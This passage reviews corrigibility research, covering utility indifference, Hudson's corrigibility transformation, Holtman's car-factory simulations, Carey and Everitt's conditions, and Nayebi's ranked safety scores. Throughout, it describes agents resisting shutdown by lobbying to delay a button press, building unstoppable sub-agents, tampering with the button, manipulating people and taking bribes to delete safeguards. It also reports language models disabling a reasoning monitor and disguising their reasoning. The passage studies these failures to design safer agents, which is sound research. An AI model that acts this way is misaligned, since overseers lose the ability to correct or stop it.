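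Effective disbelief adopts as a goal the behaviour that Fallenstein objected to. Suppose an agent gets a fixed reward whenever some event happens, and it cannot influence the event. Its actions affect its reward only if the event doesn't happen, so it plans only for that case. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that it behaves exactly like an agent that thinks the event impossible, and they acknowledge that it would bet against the event at any odds. This can be useful. If the event is "no human checks this guest's ID", a robot at a venue behaves as if a human checked every guest, although the venue pays for checking only 1%. That is a good argument for using the method where nobody can offer the robot a bet, but not for using it on a capable agent that can look for one.

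For a seamless transition, the agent receives a corrective reward much like the correction term f. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this correction isn't stable, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected reward under the new goal.

They don't apply this tweak to sub-agents, but it would make a difference there because it gives the agent a small stake in what happens after a press. If the correction subtracts 99.9% of the expected shutdown utility, the unstoppable machines, with their −1000, lower the agent's utility by 1 whenever someone presses the button. The agent then builds stoppable machines if it thinks the chance of a press is above 1%. But it is no longer indifferent to shutdown. If the unstoppable machines already exist, it will give up a little utility to prevent a press.

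### Scoring actions as if the agent could refuse

*Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Hudson doesn't pay the agent for lost utility. Each action instead includes a choice to accept or refuse any update, including shutdown, that arrives through an official channel. Refusing is free, so an agent with the original goal would have no reason to pay for any other way of preventing updates. Hudson then replaces the original goal with a score:

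score = reward predicted for the action if the agent refuses updates, plus a bonus δ if it accepts them

The prediction covers the whole future under the original goal, but the agent maximises only the score of its present action. Suppose a direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses to shut down, a detour to disable the off switch costs 1, and δ is 0.5:

| Route | Refuse updates | Accept updates |
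|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | **10.5** |
| Detour to disable the switch | 9 | 9.5 |

The agent takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. Hudson proves that, until the first update request, it serves the original goal as well as an agent that pursues that goal directly. The method also addresses the problem in *Double Corrigibility*. The agent receives its score before it carries out the action, so rewiring the predictor could raise only later scores, which the agent ignores.

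In Hudson's first experiment, small neural networks had to cross a grid on which two tiles could each trigger a shutdown with 90% probability. One tile stood for the official shutdown channel, and each tile had a button that could disable it. Over 64 training runs, the transformed agents accepted official shutdowns in 89.06% of tests with both tiles active and 92.19% with only the official one active, close to the maximum possible. Agents of every other design accepted them in fewer than 10% of tests. Agents that could not refuse learned to press the button that disabled the official tile, in 62.5% and 79.69% of tests respectively. This supports Hudson's claim that removing the ability to refuse just leads agents to resist in other ways.

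The comparison with rewarded agents is weaker evidence. Agents of one design received a reward of 128 for accepting shutdown and only 32 for reaching the goal, but still accepted less than 10% of the time. Those agents had clearly not learned to maximise their reward. They had always refused shutdown during pretraining, and then trained for only 1,024 more episodes.

In a second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit could change an agent's goal. The transformed agents accepted about 95% to 98% of these changes, while ordinary agents refused nearly all of them. Agents that couldn't refuse mostly avoided the supervised fruit.

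Hudson also told language models to cheat on impossible coding tests while a monitor read their reasoning. Most of the models readily disabled the monitor when they could. When Hudson told them to act as if they would disable the monitor but to leave it on, they almost never disabled it, and they almost stopped disguising their reasoning. The prompt told them to leave the monitor on, so this mainly shows that they follow instructions.

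The transformation removes the original form of the second failure. The predicted reward is calculated as if the agent keeps running whether or not the arm presses the button, so the agent gains nothing by building the arm. But the scoring rule allows a version of Fallenstein's bet, which Hudson doesn't discuss. Suppose someone offers to pay the agent 100 if it is still running after a press, and to take its 10 if it is not. The deal scores 110 because the score is calculated as if the agent will refuse to shut down. The agent takes the deal and presses the button, then accepts the shutdown because of the bonus and loses everything. This is consistent with Hudson's theorems, because the performance guarantee ends at the first update request and the definition of a corrigible goal requires only that the agent choose as it would if official updates never took effect.

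Without an extension, the first failure remains, and the agent still builds the unstoppable machines. In a footnote, *Corrigibility Transformation* warns that the method doesn't discourage the agent from preventing updates when it loses nothing by doing so, so operators must ensure that disrupting the channel leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. This condition isn't met if the button is worth more to the agent as scrap than in place.

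For sub-agents, Hudson adds a penalty larger than any possible gain to every action that creates an incorrigible agent, so the agent never takes such an action. Hudson also lets the agent refuse updates to its sub-agents as well as to itself. But the designers need a list of the actions to penalize, and Hudson leaves a full definition to others. As a stopgap, Hudson suggests listing actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. The control software in "Corrigibility" could be ordinary code with no stop function, which such a list would miss.

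## Holtman's repair and the price of keeping shutdown working

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020; first version 2019) tries to give the agent its own reason to keep shutdown working, rather than relying on a list of forbidden actions as Hudson does. He claims to meet all five desiderata and supports the claim with proofs and with simulations of a car factory.

### A goal the agent can lose

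Holtman attributes part of the first failure to how "Corrigibility" models the agent. The paper's utility function evaluates the agent's behaviour from outside the world, where nothing can alter it. Because the agent cannot lose its goal, it has no reason to protect any of it, including the part that makes it shut down.

Holtman therefore makes the goal part of the world, where the agent, a person or an accident can change it. When the agent considers rewriting its goal, it predicts what its rewritten self would do and scores the result by its current goal, so it avoids rewrites that would make its behaviour worse by that standard.

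The correction term changes too. In simplified notation, it is:

f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x)

x is the state of the world when the button is pressed. V_N(x) is the expected future utility of an agent with the normal goal, and V_S(x) is that of an agent with the shutdown goal, each measured by the agent's own utility function. The 2015 correction is calculated from the action before the press, using what would have followed if the button had not been pressed. Holtman's correction is calculated from the state x itself, so it never conditions on an event of probability zero.

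### The car factory

An agent runs a factory for 25 steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. The public slowly turns against petrol cars and, unless the agent lobbies, presses the button at the end of step 6. A petrol car scores 2 before the press and −2 after it, while an electric car always scores 1. The agent can also build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity for lobbying, which moves the press earlier or later.

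Without a correction, the agent obeys the button but lobbies to delay the press whenever lobbying has any effect. If each round of lobbying delays the press by 1.5 steps or more, the press never comes during the factory's lifetime. Raising the post-press score for an electric car to exactly 2 stops the lobbying. At 1.5 the agent still delays the press, and at 2.5 it hastens the press, so this fix is as sensitive to the exact value as the fixed shutdown reward.

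With the correction, the agent stops lobbying. It values each step's score at 90% of the previous step's, and 19 steps remain after the press. Over those steps, petrol cars at their old score would earn about 173 and electric cars about 86.5, so the correction is the difference, about 86.5. The agent switches to electric cars and gets 86.5 + 86.5 = 173, the same total it would have expected without a press. Holtman ran the simulation at five levels of lobbying power, and each time the agent built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars afterwards.

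The correction's effect depends on where its calculation starts. Holtman also tried a version that starts one step before the button press. If the agent lobbied in that step, its nine petrol cars count as +18 in one term and −18 in the other, which yields a bonus of 36. Early rewards are worth more, so an agent with enough lobbying power lobbies to have the button pressed sooner.

### What the correction protects

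The new correction gives the agent a reason to keep its shutdown goal but no reason to keep the equipment that this goal needs. The factory's figures show why:

| Situation at the press | Earned after the press | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 86.5 | 173 − 86.5 = 86.5 | **173** |
| The agent has erased its shutdown goal and keeps building petrol cars | −173 | 173 − 86.5 = 86.5 | **−86.5** |
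| The electric line no longer works | 0 | 173 − 0 = 173 | **173** |

V_S is calculated for an agent whose shutdown goal is intact. If the real agent erases that goal, its expected utility falls but V_S doesn't, so the correction doesn't make up the loss. Holtman proves that the agent will therefore protect its shutdown goal if there is any chance of a press and keeping the goal doesn't otherwise lower its utility. This improves on the 2015 formula, in which the subtracted term falls along with the agent's own expected utility. But a broken electric line lowers V_S and the agent's expected utility equally, so the agent again has no incentive to prevent the failure.

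In one simulation, a fault will disable the electric line at step 10, and the agent can prevent this at step 3 by giving up one car. The uncorrected agent prevents the fault, but the corrected agent does not, so after the button is pressed it builds electric cars for three steps and then stands idle. The corrected agent also halts production in step 6 to install a better petrol line, although it can foresee that the button will be pressed before it uses the line.

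In another example, the agent can add a second petrol line run by a sub-agent. It can choose a version that stops when the main agent sends a signal or one that never stops, and both cost the same. The corrected agent is indifferent between them. By the logic of Theorem 6, it would choose the unstoppable version if that were slightly cheaper. If the agent receives only 90% of the correction, it chooses the stoppable line, but it then lobbies a little to delay the button press.

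### A price for losing control

Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 whenever V_S, the utility still achievable under the shutdown goal, falls below 5. V_S drops to 0 if the electric line is dead, and it becomes negative if the petrol line is unstoppable, because the ten petrol cars subtract 20 per step and the electric cars add only 10. With the penalty, the agent gives up the one car to prevent the fault, and it builds the stoppable line.

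The penalty is part of the normal goal, so V_N includes it too. It therefore counts equally whether or not the button is pressed, and gives the agent no reason to change the timing.

This resolves the conflict between the fourth and fifth desiderata by changing what the fifth refers to. Before the shutdown button is pressed, the agent maximises the normal goal plus the penalty, which is not quite U_N. Holtman treats the difference as a permissible exception. The exception is reasonable, since maximising U_N exactly produced the unstoppable machines, but it weakens the fifth desideratum. The designers must also decide in advance how much a working shutdown is worth.

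The threshold is crude as well. Suppose the factory ran for ever and the unstoppable line made only four petrol cars per step. After a press, the two lines together would earn 10 − 8 = 2 per step, or 20 after discounting. That is above the threshold of 5, so the penalty would not apply, and the agent would build this line to save a trivial amount.

Holtman points out a more basic gap. A sub-agent might make only petrol engines. The shutdown goal counts finished cars, so the agent loses no utility under that goal if the engine line never stops. Even if the line had a stop function, the goal would give the agent no reason to use it.

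He expects that advanced agents will usually want sub-agents they can stop and redirect, because they can't be sure what they will need later. He also suggests making stoppable components cheaper, or penalising unstoppable sub-agents directly. Such a penalty requires defining "stopped" and what counts as a sub-agent that the agent created. For example, if the agent has been funding a hobby club whose members build engines for it, it can withdraw the money, but it is unclear whether it should disband the club. Holtman's claim that the design meets the fourth desideratum rests on the assumption that the agent's ordinary preference for control will be enough, but it was not enough in the case of the construction machines.

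### The arm, when it is free

Holtman also simulated the arm that presses the button after bad luck. At step 3, the agent can build the arm at no cost and gamble. If it wins, it makes 20 cars. If it loses, it makes none and the arm presses the button.

The 2015 design gambled at every chance of winning Holtman tried, even 0.3. His own agent declined at 0.3 and 0.4, was indifferent at 0.5 and gambled at 0.6 and 0.7. It considers only the true odds because a button press neither helps nor harms it, so it no longer "manages the news". But at 0.6 it still builds a device that may press its own button, which Holtman concedes violates the third desideratum. He would prevent this by making the device expensive and offering the same gamble without it.

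The button needs similar protection. If pressing or disabling the button would lose the agent 1% of one step's production, the agent leaves it alone. If tampering doesn't change production, the agent is indifferent, and if tampering raises production by 1%, it tampers. Holtman proposes a control centre that keeps sending signed messages permitting the agent to pursue its normal goal. People press the button by stopping the messages, so to disable it the agent would have to steal or crack the signing key. The second and third desiderata therefore depend on both engineering and a normal goal that gives the agent no separate reason to interfere.

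### What the proof covers

Holtman's proof requires that the agent always have a best action that leaves its goal unchanged, and that neither its rewards nor the behaviour of the rest of the world depend on which goal it has. Under these conditions, he proves that the agent acts exactly like a maximiser of the penalised normal goal before the shutdown button is pressed, and exactly like a maximiser of the shutdown goal afterwards. These results cover the first desideratum and the modified fifth. He supports the other three with arguments and simulations rather than proofs.

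The first condition fails if someone offers the agent enough. In one simulation, a cat appears and offers extra petrol cars if the agent deletes its correction term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then lobbies to delay the button press. A separate penalty of 10,000 for any change of goal raises the threshold. The agent then refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. But a large penalty leads the agent to devote a lot of resources to guarding against unlikely dangers such as meteorites. It also makes the agent vulnerable to extortion, since the agent will give two cars to anyone who threatens to alter its goal, even if the threat is barely credible.

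If the third condition fails, the agent can gain from what Holtman calls virtual self-sabotage. It builds a detector that reads its goal and halts electric production if it finds the pure shutdown goal. The real agent never triggers the detector, because its full goal also contains the normal part and the correction. The imaginary agent in V_S does have the pure shutdown goal, so the detector halts production only in the imaginary factory. V_S still enters the correction with a minus sign, so when it falls from 86.5 to 0, the correction rises to 173. A press is now worth about 259 to the real agent, which lobbies for an early one. An improved correction removes this trick by leaving the agent's full goal in place in both imaginary worlds, so the detector never finds the pure shutdown goal.

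On the Alignment Forum, a critic objected that Holtman had proved something much narrower than the word "corrigible" suggests. The result applies to an agent that operates in a known environment and whose designers can already identify the event "button pressed" in its model of the world. Holtman broadly agreed. He said he had proved specific properties under stated conditions, as mathematical papers do, and was offering a way to reduce risk, not eliminate it. His defence of the method is fair, but the critic was right that the result is narrow.

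A commenter on *New paper*, the forum post in which Holtman announced the work, raised the more practical concern that training a model on such a goal may not produce a model that has it. Holtman agreed that something could get lost in training. He preferred to add the correction to a finished agent, but he did not know whether anyone could do this with a neural network.

### When indifference is enough

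Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, approach the problem from the other side and ask what would have to be true for indifference to work. They want an agent that obeys shutdown requests and keeps people "vigilant", meaning that people request shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse for them. The agent must also be "cautious": it must not make itself so indispensable that switching it off does harm. Their Proposition 16 shows that utility indifference achieves a weak form of this, in which the agent obeys every request that actually arises, under four conditions:

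1. Any first action that is best for the normal goal, assuming no request comes, leaves people vigilant.
2. After any such action, the agent can still shut down completely, sub-agents included.
3. Whatever the agent does, there is some chance of a request and some chance of none.
4. Shutdown never leaves people below a neutral level of utility on average.

The proposition keeps the fifth desideratum, because the agent still chooses its first action by the normal goal alone. But the second condition assumes that unstoppable machines are never worth building. Holtman's penalty is best understood as a way to make that condition true more often, by changing which actions are best. Carey and Everitt list his paper among the indifference methods and conclude that no earlier algorithm meets all the criteria for corrigibility, but they don't analyse the penalty.

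The first condition can fail even when sub-agents are not an issue. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, a person is equally likely to want the agent on or off and, if left alone, asks for what they want. Manipulation can stop the person from requesting a shutdown they want, and the agent's normal goal happens to reward manipulation slightly. The indifferent agent therefore manipulates the person and then obeys whatever request it receives. The person's average utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if they shut the agent down at once. The correction doesn't prevent this because the agent isn't manipulating the person to avoid a press. Holtman similarly concedes that an agent meeting all his requirements may still lobby "for other reasons".

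Carey and Everitt also analyse causal indifference, which treats the shutdown request as an outside intervention and gives fixed weights to the cases with and without a request. Olah and Taylor's attempt also treated the request this way. Under causal indifference, the agent has a reason to keep its sub-agents stoppable, so the second condition only requires that some obedient plan exists. However, the method fails the fifth desideratum, because the agent gives up normal utility to prepare for shutdown however unlikely a real request is. The agent also manipulates the person in the counterexample.

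Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises the normal goal only among plans that guarantee obedience, vigilance and caution. This solves the problem by definition and openly gives the fifth desideratum, pursuit of the normal goal, lower priority. But vigilance and caution both refer to what people really value, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who could specify that would have much less need for a shutdown button.

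### Putting the switch before the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, ranks five separate scores instead of relying on people's true values. The first score rewards the agent for waiting for human approval before it acts. The next three, in order, reward it for keeping the off switch available, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects. The last rewards it for doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss on the safety scores.

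In Nayebi's theorem for a single step, the agent maximises the task score "subject to" the other four. This is weaker than the fifth desideratum, since an agent that has to wait for permission does not behave like a U_N maximiser. But the designers no longer need to guess a figure such as 10,000, because safety comes first however much the task could offer.

An agent that ranks safety first could end up checking its switch forever. Nayebi avoids this by scoring each action on how much it changes the switch's expected condition compared with doing nothing. The best possible score is zero, for no change, so the agent gains nothing from extra checks. But the formula penalises changes in either direction, so it also penalises repairing a broken switch, which Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to do.

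The design stipulates that sub-agents are corrigible. The action that creates a sub-agent copies all five scores into it, so the design doesn't have to give the agent an incentive to make its sub-agents obey. Nayebi suggests hard-wiring this copying, and proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent, such as one altered by an attacker, will ever break the rules, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

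A condition that matters more in practice is that the guarantee for longer runs requires each safety margin to be larger than anything the agent could gain later by misbehaving now. The inequalities in Nayebi's theorem allow this only if the agent values each step at less than an eleventh of the step before, whereas Holtman's factory agent values it at nine tenths. An agent as impatient as the theorem requires would hardly plan ahead, so it would have little reason to resist shutdown and would be poorly suited to running a factory.
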